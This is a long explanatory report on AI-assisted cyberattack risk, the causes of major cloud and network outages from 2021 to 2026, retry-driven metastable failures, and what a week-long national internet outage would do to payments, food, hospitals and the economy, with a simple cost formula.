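Defenders have an advantage because a software maker that finds a flaw first can fix it for every customer, while an attacker has to exploit it one victim at a time. OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, AI found the PHP flaws before attackers did. If makers can use AI to remove old flaws faster than programmers add new ones, attackers will eventually have fewer to exploit. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that security experts think established controls can largely contain the threat. The NCSC's finding that AI-assisted attackers use familiar weaknesses supports this view.

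Both arguments can be right because they apply to different organisations. A large company that updates quickly benefits whenever AI finds a flaw and the vendor fixes it. A small firm with an abandoned web server does not benefit, and each published fix shows attackers another way in. This second group is large, since half of vulnerable PHP systems may never be patched. Large organisations also depend on small suppliers, so updating their own systems quickly does not fully protect them.

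The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University wants people to judge the danger by attack data instead of headlines. According to Lindsay's summary of CSET's findings, ransomware and other destructive attacks have by some measures fallen in recent months, even as AI has exposed more vulnerabilities. NCSC officials said much the same in September and again in early November, when software makers were issuing record numbers of patches but attacks had not risen to match.

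Other evidence is mixed. The non-profit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse recorded 1,969 data breaches in the first half of 2026, about 10% fewer than a year earlier. But experts told Stevenson that ransomware and the exploitation of flaws had both intensified, which contradicts CSET on ransomware. Neither side has complete data, because many victims never report an attack and disclosure rules keep changing. Totals can also depend heavily on one doubtful claim. The Clearinghouse's 343 million exposed records include 275 million from a breach of the Canvas education platform, a number supplied by the attackers, while public filings confirm about 18,400 people affected.

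The NCSC's "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks could occur even if the total number of attacks stayed flat or fell. For example, AI-assisted attacks could quadruple from 100 to 400 a month while total attacks fell 5%, from 1,000 to 950. So far, attackers may have used AI mostly to do familiar work more efficiently.

CSET's argument is a good reason to doubt that AI has already caused a wave of destruction, but it is weaker evidence about the next year. Victims can take months to discover an intrusion, as SolarWinds' customers did. The strongest models have been available only briefly, mostly behind safeguards, and open models have yet to match them.

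## How the internet could fail for days

The CrowdStrike update crashed computers but left the internet working, so CrowdStrike could send out the corrected file online. If the internet fails, engineers lose their usual way of delivering a repair, and sometimes their means of talking to each other.

People say "the internet is down" when any of several things fails. Opening a web page requires a physical connection, a route between networks, a way to look up the site's address, working servers, and electricity for all of these.

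| Layer | What it does | Who runs it | Recorded failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cables and radio links | Carry the signals | Telephone companies, and groups of companies that share ocean cables | Red Sea, September 2025 |
| Routing | Finds a path from one network to another | Tens of thousands of separate networks, each choosing its own routes | Facebook, October 2021 |
| Name lookup | Turns a name such as example.com into a numerical address | Twelve organisations at the top level, companies such as Verisign for endings like .com, and each site's owner or a hired firm below that | Amazon, October 2025 |
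| Cloud and content services | Run websites and applications, and deliver copies to users | Mostly large companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare | Cloudflare, November 2025; Microsoft 365, November 2026 |
| Electricity | Powers everything above | Grid operators, with batteries and generators as a reserve | Spain and Portugal, April 2025 |

When a page won't load, the user usually cannot tell which layer has failed, but the remedy depends on the layer. For example, a spare cable does not help if the name lookup is broken.

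### Cables and routes

On 6 September 2025, two cable systems that link Asia with Europe failed near Jeddah in the Red Sea, probably because a ship dragged its anchor over them. Internet users in India, Pakistan and the Gulf had slow or unreliable service. Microsoft told Azure cloud customers that it had rerouted traffic through the Middle East, which would be slower but would still arrive.

Repairing an ocean cable can take weeks, since a specialist ship has to reach the break, lift the two ends and join them. Users rarely lose service for that long where other cables exist. Tonga had only one international cable when a volcanic eruption broke it in January 2022, and its main island waited about five weeks for the repair.

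Networks find routes to each other using a common set of rules called the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network announces which addresses it can deliver to, and its neighbours pass the announcement on. If a network withdraws its announcements, the rest of the internet has no path to it, even though its cables and computers are intact.

Facebook caused its own outage on 4 October 2021. During routine maintenance, an engineer ran a command to assess the capacity of the private network that connects the company's data centres, and it disconnected all of them. Facebook's engineers later explained that a checking program should have blocked the command but had a bug. The company's name servers, which tell other computers where to find facebook.com, were programmed to withdraw their routes whenever they lost contact with the data centres. That rule is sensible when one site has a fault, because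 users then go to another site, but this time every site lost contact at once, so all the name servers withdrew their routes.

The routes to key name servers had disappeared by 15:58 UTC, according to *The Router Change That Deleted Facebook* (2026). The paper also repeats a Reuters figure of 3.5 billion affected users, which counts everyone who uses Facebook's apps, not just those who tried to open one during the outage. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* compared the effect to pulling the cables out of every data centre at once. WhatsApp and Instagram also went down for almost six hours, according to ThousandEyes' *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week*.

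### Names, clouds and content

Computers inside a cloud provider also find each other by name. DynamoDB is an Amazon database service that many of Amazon's other services use to track their work. At 06:48 UTC on 20 October 2025, the name record for DynamoDB in Amazon's northern Virginia region became empty, so other systems could not find the database there.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to a conflict between two copies of a program that automatically updates Amazon's name records. A planning program writes lists of the machines that should receive traffic, and three copies of the updating program put the latest list into use. One copy was running unusually slowly. Meanwhile, another copy installed a newer list and began deleting old ones. The slow copy then replaced the newer list with its own outdated one, because it had checked the list's age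 only once, before the delay. The other copy deleted that outdated list as part of its clean-up, which left the record with no addresses. The automation could not correct this, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

The outage lasted 14 and a half hours and stopped the messaging service Signal for several hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. It also affected customers outside Virginia. For about an hour and a half, some users of Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region of the world, because a defect sent their login checks to Virginia.

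Cloudflare, which filters and delivers traffic for other companies' websites, failed a month later. On 18 November 2025 it changed the permissions on a database. After the change, a query also read a part of the database it had previously ignored, so it returned duplicate entries. The results went into a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise automated visitors. The file normally listed about 60 traits, but the duplicates pushed it past the traffic software's limit of 200, and the software crashed (Cloudflare, 2025).

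Like CrowdStrike's Channel File 291, the file changed often and went to the whole network within minutes. The failure affected X, OpenAI, Anthropic and many other services, according to ThousandEyes. It began at 11:20 UTC, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything worked by 17:06.

Cloudflare's engineers at first mistook the accident for an attack. The company produced a new file every five minutes, and for a while only some were bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's systems, happened to go down at the same time.

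Microsoft's failure of November 2026 lasted longest. In July the company had updated the gateway servers that receive Outlook email traffic, introducing a defect that made a server use up its processor and memory under heavy load. The defect was worse on newer machines, which have more processor cores. Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on weaker machines, according to Constantin (2026), *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*.

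Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that exposed the defect on 12 November: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the meeting service Teams had moved to the email gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft says its servers could normally have handled all three together. Constantin reports that capacity had fallen by nearly 14%. Each remaining server therefore had to carry about 16% more traffic than usual even before the Teams traffic arrived.

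When a server stopped responding, Microsoft's systems moved its traffic to a healthy one, which then hit the same defect. More than 80% of the servers were unresponsive within two hours. The outage reached 74 countries and officially lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, though Redmond (2026) wrote in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* that his email returned after nearly 18 hours. Some servers had been failing for about 15 hours before Microsoft realised it had a larger problem, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026).

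### Why recovery takes longer than the repair

In three of these failures, engineers dealt with the original fault long before the service was back to normal.

| Outage | Original fault corrected after | Service back to normal after |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, October 2025 | 2 hours 37 minutes | 14 hours 32 minutes |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 3 hours 10 minutes | 5 hours 46 minutes |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | About 15 hours for the first servers | 23 hours 50 minutes, with an email backlog afterwards |

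A temporary problem can overload a system so that the overload sustains itself after the problem has gone. Computer scientists call this a metastable failure. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 such failures at 11 organisations. Retries were the most common sustaining cause, occurring in more than half of the failures. When a program gets no answer, it sends its request again, which adds to the load.

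Charapko (2024) uses a hypothetical server that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 750. Suppose the server handles requests in order, and each customer's program retries up to twice if it gets no answer within four seconds. Then the server stops for ten seconds.

| Moment | Requests waiting, without retries | Requests waiting, with two retries |
|---|---|---|
| The server stops | 0 | 0 |
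| It restarts ten seconds later | 7,500 | 13,500 |
| 20 seconds after the restart | 2,500 | 38,500 |
| 30 seconds after the restart | 0 | 51,000 |

Without retries, the server has 250 requests a second of spare capacity and clears the backlog in half a minute. With retries, a new request joins a queue more than 13 seconds long. The customer's program gives up after four seconds and tries again, but the earlier requests stay in the queue, so the server eventually works on all three copies. Each customer now generates three requests, so 2,250 arrive every second and the queue grows by 1,250 a second. The server runs at full speed, but every answer it sends is too late to be useful.

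A system like this can get stuck whenever *L* × (1 + *r*) is greater than *C*, where *L* is the normal load, *r* the number of retries and *C* the capacity. The server in the example would be safe only with a normal load below 333 requests a second, a third of its capacity. When a system runs close to its limit, a single retry per request is enough to create this risk. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the case of a system built for about 300 requests a second, where 280 requests and 280 retries add up to 560.

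Companies run their systems above the safe level because idle capacity is expensive. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Adding a cache, which stores recent answers and handles 90% of requests, lets the system serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, all 3,000 requests go to the database, ten times what it can handle.

Engineers usually end such an overload by turning requests away, as they did in over 55% of the incidents that Huang and colleagues studied. Emptying the queue once may not be enough. In the example, customers' programs would keep sending 2,250 requests a second for another four seconds, and within 3.2 seconds the queue would again be too long for anyone to get an answer in time. If the server also admitted only one request in three, it would handle at most 750 a second and could answer them promptly, so the retries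 would gradually stop.

Amazon's engineers had to do much the same. After the database came back, the program that manages Amazon's physical servers tried to renew its contact with all of them at once. The renewals took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for it. Nearly two hours later, engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines running the program to empty their queues, and the program recovered in a little over an hour. Clearing the remaining backlogs took most of the day.

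Cloudflare's control panel failed again after the company had fixed its file, because a backlog of login attempts and retries overwhelmed it. At Microsoft, waiting traffic swamped servers as soon as they restarted. That failure was only partly metastable, because the defect was still there when each server came back. Undoing Microsoft's latest changes would not have removed the defect, because the faulty change was more than three months old.

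Email outages also create a backlog, as Fortune's *Microsoft’s Outlook outage didn’t end when it was fixed* (2026) explains. When a mail provider is down, other providers hold the messages addressed to it and keep trying to deliver them. Few messages are lost, but millions arrive when the provider returns, and clearing them can take hours or days. Retries can also burden other organizations. During Facebook's outage, billions of devices kept looking up its address, and Krebs on Security (2021) reported that the non-profit Packet Clearing House saw a 40% rise in stray name-lookup traffic worldwide.

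Huang and colleagues could study only failures serious enough for a public report, so their figures do not show how often such failures happen. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Amazon employees write that ordinary safeguards prevent or limit the vast majority of cloud failures. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes metastability as rare in general but surprisingly common among widely reported outages.

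### Repair tools that depend on the broken system

Facebook's engineers could not repair their network remotely because their tools ran on it. APNIC Labs' *Learning from Facebook’s Mistakes* quotes an employee who reported "No internal tooling" and said people were just standing around. Engineers had to enter a data centre in person to reverse the change, according to Engineering Playbook's *Facebook 2021*, an anonymous summary that matches the company's own account. Facebook had also made its data centres hard to enter and its routers hard to alter, to protect them against intruders.

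Facebook then had to restart gradually. Its data centres' electricity use had dropped by tens of megawatts, and engineers feared that restoring all traffic at once could overload electrical equipment and cause new crashes.

Amazon lost some of its internal tools for almost an hour and a half, until engineers gave them a temporary way to reach the database. Its customers could not open support requests for nearly three hours. The support site moved to another region as designed, but a system that checks accounts then returned wrong results and locked out legitimate users. At Cloudflare, most customers who were not already logged in could not reach the control panel, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare product that had failed. This presumably kept some of them from routing their websites around Cloudflare.

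### From hours to days

Some cloud services have already failed for days. A software bug and the retries that followed disrupted several IBM cloud services for 73.5 hours in June 2021, according to Huang and colleagues. A Microsoft 365 incident in 2026, longer than the November one, began on 31 August at 14:56 UTC, and Microsoft did not consider every service recovered until 3 September, about 67 hours later, according to Suped's *Microsoft 365 outage disrupts Exchange Online mail flow*. Duration can be a poor measure of an outage's severity, though. The main flow of email returned on 1 September, and availability was above 99% the next day. By the end, the remaining fault affected under 1% of Microsoft's infrastructure, according to updates relayed in OpenText's *Some users may be unable to connect to Microsoft 365 Exchange Online* (2026).

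A complete failure lasting several days would probably need something worse than a faulty update.

**Physical damage** to cables takes a minimum time to repair, as it did in Tonga. Cutting off a large, well-connected country would take many breaks at once. There are few repair ships, so the last cable might not be fixed for months.

**Destroyed data** is a greater danger than damaged machines, because a provider can buy new machines. A fire at a South Korean government data centre in September 2025 stopped hundreds of public services, some for weeks, and destroyed 858 terabytes of officials' files that had no outside backup. A cloud provider that lost its record of which customer's data was on which disk might be unable to restore service even if every disk were intact.

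**Circular dependencies** can leave two systems each waiting for the other to start. Suppose a cloud provider's engineers log in through another company's identity service, which itself runs on the provider's cloud. Either system could restart while the other was working, but if both stopped, the engineers would need a separate way to log in that had been set up beforehand. Companies rarely restart all their systems after a full shutdown, so they may discover these loops only in an emergency.

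**An active attacker** could combine these problems. Amazon's engineers found the empty name record within 50 minutes, and nobody interfered with the repair. An attacker with the same access could also have destroyed data and timed a second strike for the restart, when servers are easiest to overload. Cloudflare's initial mistake suggests that staff could also lose hours deciding whether they faced an accident or an attack.

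**A power cut** that outlasts backup supplies would stop every other layer of the internet. Large data centres keep generator fuel for a day or more, but the batteries on many mobile phone masts last only a few hours. Grid engineers need working communications to coordinate a restart, and telephone companies need power from the grid, so each recovery can delay the other. Even a short power failure can cause a longer outage. In June 2014, a loss of power led to retries that disrupted Amazon's SimpleDB database for more than four hours.

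**A solar storm** is the most discussed natural cause of a global failure. A severe storm induces electric currents in long conductors on the ground. Optical fibre is not affected, but ocean cables also contain a copper conductor that powers amplifiers along the route. Sangeetha Abdu Jyothi warned in 2021 that a very large storm could disable many of these amplifiers and disconnect continents for months. Jorge Castellanos and colleagues then measured voltages on four ocean cables during periods of high solar activity, and estimated in 2022 that even a storm like that of 1859, the strongest on record, would not damage them. Their measurements are better evidence than the earlier warning, which was based on little data about how cables behave in storms. The power grid is more vulnerable, and a storm in March 1989 blacked out Quebec for about nine hours.

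### No single centre, but a few large ones

No company or government runs the internet as a whole, and no single switch can turn it off. Networks choose their own routes, so they can send traffic around a neighbouring network that has failed, as they did after the Red Sea cable cuts. The top level of the domain name system comes closest to being a centre, but it has twelve operators with copies at more than a thousand sites, and they deliberately run several different programs. Email is a network of thousands of independent systems, as Fortune points out, so people using Gmail could still write to each other while Microsoft's service was down.

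Large providers are very unlikely to all fail at once by coincidence. If each of five had one day-long outage a year, on a random date, two or more would fail on the same day about once in 37 years, and all five about once in 18 billion years. Only a common cause, or a cascade from one provider to the next, could plausibly stop them all together.

Both are more plausible because so many smaller services run on the three largest clouds. In a 2020 study of the 100,000 most popular websites, Aqsa Kashaf and colleagues found that 89% relied on an outside company for name lookup, content delivery or security certificates and had no alternative if that company failed. In October 2016 attackers flooded one such company, the name-lookup provider Dyn, with traffic from hijacked cameras and other devices. Twitter, Netflix and Reddit became unreachable for many users on and off for much of a day, even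 though their own servers were working.

Decentralisation is therefore a strong reason to expect the network to keep working, but a much weaker one for the services people use on it. During the Amazon and Cloudflare outages, traffic could still cross the internet, but a large share of the services people wanted to reach did not respond. A working network hardly helps an airline whose booking system is hosted by Amazon during such an outage, but it makes recovery much easier because engineers elsewhere can still communicate and send fixes.

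Independent networks also share BGP, and many buy their routers from the same few manufacturers. A fault in either could spread between networks that have no commercial connection. A shared fault has disabled an entire network once. On 27 October 1980 a faulty machine on the ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, sent out three garbled versions of a status message, numbered so that each appeared newer than one of the others. Every machine ran the same software, so they all passed the messages around endlessly and could not handle other traffic. The network was unusable for several hours, even though it had far fewer machines than a large office has today.

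In August 2010 researchers sent an unusual but valid BGP announcement across the internet as an experiment. Some Cisco routers corrupted it as they passed it on, so neighbouring routers dropped their connections to them. The researchers stopped within about half an hour, and the disruption reached only around 1% of the internet's routes, mostly because other networks used different routers. An attacker would have no reason to stop, and would probably look for a similar flaw in the most widely used equipment.

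## What several days without the internet would do

No large country has lost the internet completely for a week while its electricity stayed on, so the evidence comes from smaller failures. A British parliamentary committee thought an immediate and complete disconnection of the country was implausible. But according to *What if the internet went down?*, it saw a possible tipping point at which the remaining routes would be too full to carry data around the damage.

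In this scenario, the public internet and mobile data stop working nationwide for seven days. Electricity stays on at first, and private networks keep working only if they don't use the failed cables or equipment.

### The closest recorded cases

Rogers, one of Canada's three largest telephone and internet companies, lost its network just before five in the morning on Friday 8 July 2022. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), commissioned by the regulator, traces the failure to staff who deleted a filter while tidying up router settings. Without the filter, a flood of routing information crashed the central routers within minutes. The deletion was one step in an upgrade that Rogers had rated as high-risk, but the company's software lowered the rating after the first steps went well, so nobody had to test this step in a laboratory.

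Rogers's mobile and fixed-line services shared central routers, so more than 12 million customers lost both, and service took 26 hours to return. Engineers needed about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because their own phones ran on Rogers. The company had to send them SIM cards from its competitors. Interac, which runs Canada's debit card network, also relied on Rogers, so even shops with a different internet supplier could not take debit cards. But Canada's other carriers kept working, and people could borrow a phone or pay by credit card.

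Tonga's main island spent five weeks without its only international cable in 2022. Satellite links restored some international calls within days, so a country can get by for weeks on very little capacity. But Tonga has only about 100,000 people, and many of them grow or catch some of their own food.

Spain and Portugal lost electricity at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, for several hours in some places and until the early morning in others. In many areas, communications took another two hours to return. Spanish banks measured the effects closely, so this is the best-documented case. But the outage lasted less than a day, and a power cut also stops tills, fridges and trains, which a failure of the internet alone would not.

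Governments have caused the longest failures. Egypt cut off the internet for five days in January 2011, and Iran cut most international connections for several days in June 2025, during its war with Israel. On 8 January 2026, during protests, the Iranian government began a nationwide shutdown that lasted weeks. A longer one lasted 88 days, from 28 February to 26 May (Digital Impact Lab, *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*, 2026). Traffic stayed below 1% of its earlier level for most of that time and had recovered to only 40% of the year's high by the last day (EconoTimes, *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown*, 2026).

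Around 90 million people in Iran lived for almost three months with hardly any access to the global internet. But Iran's government had two advantages that it would not have had in an accident. It had prepared by building a domestic network that can carry banking and state services when the outside connection is off. It also controlled when the shutdown ended and restored access in stages, as *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026) describes.

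The economic damage from Iran's internet shutdown is hard to measure because a war began the same day. Miller (2026), in *The Internet Blackout Did More Than Disconnect Iran*, blames the restrictions for lost jobs and investment but does not separate their effect from the war's. Miller also writes for an outlet hostile to the government.

### What each service can fall back on

The durations below assume a nationwide failure. Most are rough estimates, because the recorded cases were shorter or affected only part of a country.

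| Service | Fallback | How long it might last | Observed or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Terminals that approve cards offline, up to a limit | Hours to a few days | Observed for hours in Spain, inferred beyond that |
| Cash | Notes that people and shops already hold | About three days for a prepared household | Inferred |
| Emergency calls | Another phone network, or going to a station in person | As long as another network works | Observed for a day in Canada |
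| Hospitals | Paper records, runners and couriers | Weeks, with more errors and fewer patients | Observed at individual hospitals, inferred for a whole country |
| Food | Stock in shops, and repeat deliveries without new orders | Two or three days for fresh food, a week or more for the rest | Observed for single suppliers, inferred for a whole country |
| Fuel | Tanks at filling stations | Two to five days, or less if drivers rush to fill up | Observed regionally |
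| Electricity | Private control networks, radio, and staff at substations | Days, perhaps weeks | Inferred |
| Water | Operating pumps and valves by hand | Days to weeks, depending on staff and chemicals | Observed at single utilities, inferred for a whole country |
| Government | Radio broadcasts, open offices and paper forms | Broadcasts for weeks, benefits until the next payment is due | Partly observed |

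Satellite internet could help with every row, because the terminals do not use local cables or phone masts. Iran's deputy communications minister said in September 2026 that if Starlink, the American satellite service, spread widely, the state would have to cut the electricity in a crisis because it could no longer cut the internet. But a satellite network has limited capacity in any one area, so officials would have to reserve it for hospitals, banks and grid operators.

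### The first hours

Payments would fail first. A shop's terminal normally needs the customer's bank to approve each card payment, and a cash machine needs a connection to dispense cash. *The Impact of the 28 April 2025 Blackout on Spain's Payment Systems* (Cremades, Esandi and Pérez, 2025) reports that card payments at small Spanish shops fell by more than 80% at the worst moments of the Iberian blackout. Payments through Bizum, an app for sending money by phone, fell by about 75% over the day. The systems that settle payments between banks kept running because they had backup power and some of their computers were in Italy and Germany.

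Large shops did much better. Many had generators, and some could accept cards offline, with the terminal checking the chip and PIN itself and sending the payment later. The customer's bank must have allowed this in advance and set a maximum amount. If only the internet failed, small shops would still have light and working tills, so more of them would stay open than in Spain, but mostly for customers with cash.

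A mobile phone that has lost its own network can normally make an emergency call through any other network in range. Many Rogers customers could not do this because the company's masts kept transmitting after its central network failed, so their phones stayed connected to masts that could not complete a call. *Internal CRTC files show poor probe of Rogers outage* (Malone, 2023), an opinion article by a law professor, describes chaos among first responders and mentions a death, though that does not establish that a working phone would have saved the person.

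Canadian carriers have since agreed to carry one another's emergency calls in a major outage. Xona Partners recommended testing the arrangement with the masts on and the central network off. The agreement would not help if every carrier failed together. Police and ambulance crews usually have their own radio systems, so they could still talk to each other, but the public would have trouble reaching them.

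Hospitals would switch to paper within the hour, as many did in July 2024. They could still read patient records kept on their own servers, but not those in a system rented from a cloud provider. Electricity and water would probably continue normally at first, because utilities mostly run their plants over private networks.

### Day one

By the end of the first day, most of the damage would still be delay. Office workers could do little, and online orders would stop. The disruption could spread well beyond the places that lost their connection. During the April 2025 blackout in Spain, online spending fell even in areas that kept their electricity, probably because shops' servers were on the mainland, which had lost power, according to CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail*.

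The effect on travel is harder to judge. Planes can fly without the internet, but the airline failures of 2024 and 2026 suggest that few would take off on schedule without booking, crew and weight data. Trains and lorries would be disrupted less than planes. Nuwer, in an article for BBC Future, expected little effect on travel for a day or so, since planes could still fly.

The effects would also vary with people's jobs. In May 1998 a satellite failure cut off as many as 90% of America's 50 million pagers for days. William Dutton, who studies the social effects of technology, surveyed 250 users in Los Angeles. Managers and professionals tended to treat the failure like a snow day, but plumbers and carpenters who got their jobs by pager had no work, and single mothers worried that their children's day care could not reach them. People who find work through an app today are in a similar position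 to the plumbers.

### Day three

Cash would now be short. Several European governments advise households to keep €70 to €100 per person in cash, roughly enough for three days of essentials, but many people keep less. Cash withdrawals in Spain fell by 34% on the day of the blackout, then were more than double their usual level on each of the next two days. If cash machines were still not working, people would go to bank branches, which may be unable to check balances. A bank could pay each customer a small fixed sum against a signature and accept some fraud, but few have had to try this.

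Food shops would have gaps on their shelves. Supermarkets keep little stock, and their tills automatically generate the next day's orders. In June 2025 a cyberattack led United Natural Foods, the main distributor for the American chain Whole Foods, to shut down its network, and shelves emptied at some stores within days. In a national failure, no other distributor could replace the missing deliveries. Warehouses could still repeat last week's delivery to each shop, which would probably keep basic food moving, although with more waste and in the wrong quantities.

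Panic buying could empty fuel stations sooner than normal demand would. Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast, shut down for five days in May 2021 after a ransomware attack. Drivers rushed to fill up, and thousands of stations ran dry. In an internet failure, depots would still have fuel, but stations would have to order it by phone or messenger and take cash from drivers.

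*What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) cites CISA's 2022 guidance for emergency services, which warns of confusion and communications failures in the first 48 hours of a cyber incident. Over several days without the internet, the people running the response would also tire, and routine jobs such as payroll might have to be done by hand or stop.

### Day seven

After a week, many people would have missed wages or benefits, and a small business that had lost a week of sales may be unable to pay its staff or suppliers. If banks also could not exchange payments, the cash shortages that economists have simulated for a single bank could affect many at once. Governments could announce by radio that rent and loan payments could be delayed, as many allowed during the pandemic. The closest precedent for losing public services is South Korea's 2025 data centre fire, but Koreans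 could still use the rest of the internet.

Hospitals would stay open but treat fewer patients. They would also run low on some medicines, because pharmacies and wholesalers order electronically and hold limited stock. Ransomware has forced individual hospitals to work on paper for weeks, but they could send ambulances and laboratory samples elsewhere.

Water utilities can often run their systems by hand. In November 2023 hackers took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and staff switched to manual operation without cutting off supply. A utility could probably continue like this for a week, although one that relies on remote sensors would need more staff at its pumps and tanks than it has.

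Electricity matters most because nearly every other fallback would run out sooner without it. Matthew Zook, a geographer at the University of Kentucky, told Gizmodo that power and water systems might run for a while, but he was unsure what would happen when operators had to make adjustments. Grid operators can balance supply over private links and by telephone, but some of those links run through cables rented from telephone companies. Power stations also need fuel deliveries. No recorded internet failure has tested a national grid for a week.

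*Surviving a Catastrophic Power Outage* (2018), the best-known American study of such dependencies, examines a power cut beyond modern experience. It was written by the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a group of executives and officials that advises the president. According to Skinner, the council found that even a hospital given priority for electricity might not function if its water and sewage services were still down.

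A service can run normally only until its first essential supply runs out. Suppose a hospital has enough generator fuel for four days, oxygen for six and water for one. It can run normally for one day, and more fuel would not change that. To forecast day seven, planners would need these figures for every major service and its suppliers. The council admitted that they do not have them, reporting a lack of understanding of how sectors depend on one another and how long various services could run without electricity. Planners have the same gaps in knowledge about a long internet failure, which officials have studied less.

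Experts also disagree about how people would behave. Leonard Kleinrock, one of the internet's early engineers, predicted "disorder, panic, riots, crime and violence" early in a total shutdown. Mark Graham of the Oxford Internet Institute expected almost immediate economic collapse, but thought radio and other backup systems would soon appear. Both were answering a magazine's hypothetical question rather than reporting research.

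Past disasters are more reassuring about public order. In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) uses hurricanes to question the fear that a blackout caused by a cyberattack would set off widespread riots. Hurricane Maria cut off electricity to all of Puerto Rico in September 2017, and nearly all the island's mobile masts failed. Some homes had no power for almost a year. Order did not collapse, but researchers at George Washington University estimated that nearly 3,000 more people died than normal by the following February.

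Many people would feel isolated even if there were no violence. In 1975, a fire at a New York telephone exchange cut off phone service to 300 blocks of Manhattan for 23 days. In a survey of 190 people afterwards, more than two-thirds said being without a phone had made them feel isolated or uneasy.

### A formula for the cost

A simple estimate of the economic loss is *L* = *Y* × *d* × (1 − *m*) × *T*, where *Y* is the country's daily output, *d* is the share of it that depends on the internet, *m* is the share of the lost work that people make up later, and *T* is the number of days without the internet.

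The United States produces roughly $30 trillion a year, or $82 billion a day. Suppose that 40% of this depends on the internet, that people later make up half of what they miss, and that the failure lasts three days. The loss would be $82 billion × 0.4 × 0.5 × 3, or about $49 billion.

Nobody has measured the 40%, but the Iberian blackout gives some idea of the other terms. CaixaBank Research estimated from its customers' card payments and cash withdrawals that household spending across Spain was 34% below normal on the day of the blackout. Extra spending over the next two days reduced the net loss to 15% of a day's spending, so households made up about 56% of what they had missed. Household spending is roughly 55% of Spanish output, so the net loss came to about 8% of one day's output, or less than €400 million. This estimate is probably too low because it assumes that factories, exports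 and government lost nothing. The American example assumes a larger loss, 20% of each day's output, but the Spanish blackout left the whole morning unaffected.

People don't make up all the spending they miss in an outage. They can buy a washing machine a few days later, but most people who miss a restaurant meal don't buy an extra one afterward. Spending on restaurants and catering fell by 57% on the day of the blackout, according to CaixaBank Research.

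The share of their losses that businesses and households can make up should also shrink as the failure goes on. A factory that normally runs at 80% of capacity can make up one lost day in four days of full production, but seven lost days would take four weeks, and some customers will have gone elsewhere. On the Spanish figures, if households had lost 34% of their spending on each of seven days and the rebound had been no larger than it was, they would have made up only 8% of the lost spending. The rebound would surely have been larger after a week, but probably not seven times as large.

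Dependence on the internet may also rise as an outage goes on, because a business that can manage with existing stock and paper records for three days may not manage for seven. The table shows the American example with both changes applied.

| Length of the failure | Share of output that depends on the internet | Share made up later | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days | 40% | 50% | $49 billion |
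| Seven days | 40% | 50% | $115 billion |
| Seven days | 40% | 50% for the first three days, 20% after that | $154 billion |
| Seven days | 40% for the first three days, 60% after that | 50% for the first three days, 20% after that | $207 billion |

The last failure is a little over twice as long as the first and costs more than four times as much. The formula covers only lost output, not deaths, destroyed data or businesses that never reopen.

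### Borg's finding and the daily-cost estimates

In 2008 the US Department of Homeland Security asked Scott Borg, who ran the non-profit US Cyber Consequences Unit, what would happen if the internet went down. Borg's team studied American computer and internet outages since 2000. For each one, they read the quarterly accounts of the 20 companies that claimed to have suffered most, along with general economic statistics. Companies had claimed losses of hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but the team found surprisingly little effect. Borg told Nuwer that people did the same work two or three days later, and that the economy was used to interruptions equivalent to a holiday weekend.

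The finding is limited because none of the outages lasted more than four days, and all of them happened when far less work needed an internet connection. Quarterly accounts can also miss short losses. A company with revenue of $900 million a quarter takes in about $10 million a day, so if it loses 30% of its sales for two days and never recovers them, its quarterly revenue falls by $6 million, or 0.7%. Ordinary variation could easily hide a drop of that size.

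Newer data support Borg on short failures. *28A* (Carta and Moreno Azofra, 2025) found that Spanish card spending was 14% above normal on the day after the blackout and 37% above normal the day after that. The second figure may overstate the recovery, since many Spaniards were shopping ahead of the 1 May holiday. CaixaBank's estimate largely avoids this problem for card spending in shops, because it compares the mainland with parts of Spain that kept their power. Company sales on the day after the blackout were also higher than on a usual Tuesday, according to *The April 28 blackout in daily sales* by the Spanish tax agency, Agencia Tributaria. The agency warns against quick estimates, though, because companies report some invoices late. Its figures for both days rose slightly a week after it first published them.

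Daily-cost estimates start from the opposite assumption. NetBlocks, which monitors internet shutdowns, has an online calculator based essentially on a country's output, the size of its digital economy and the length of the shutdown. Such a calculation deducts nothing for work that people do later, so it sets *m* to zero. Allconnect, a consumer website, puts the cost of a day without the internet at $43 billion worldwide and $11 billion in the United States, without showing its method. The American figure is about 13% of a day's output, which suggests that it counts mainly the digital industries and few of the shops, factories and hospitals that use them.

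Such estimates can therefore be too high for a short failure and too low for a long one. The $11 billion is less than the $16 billion a day in the three-day example, even though that example assumes people make up half their losses. The OECD's estimate of at least $90 million for Egypt's five-day shutdown was narrower still because it counted only lost telephone and internet revenue.

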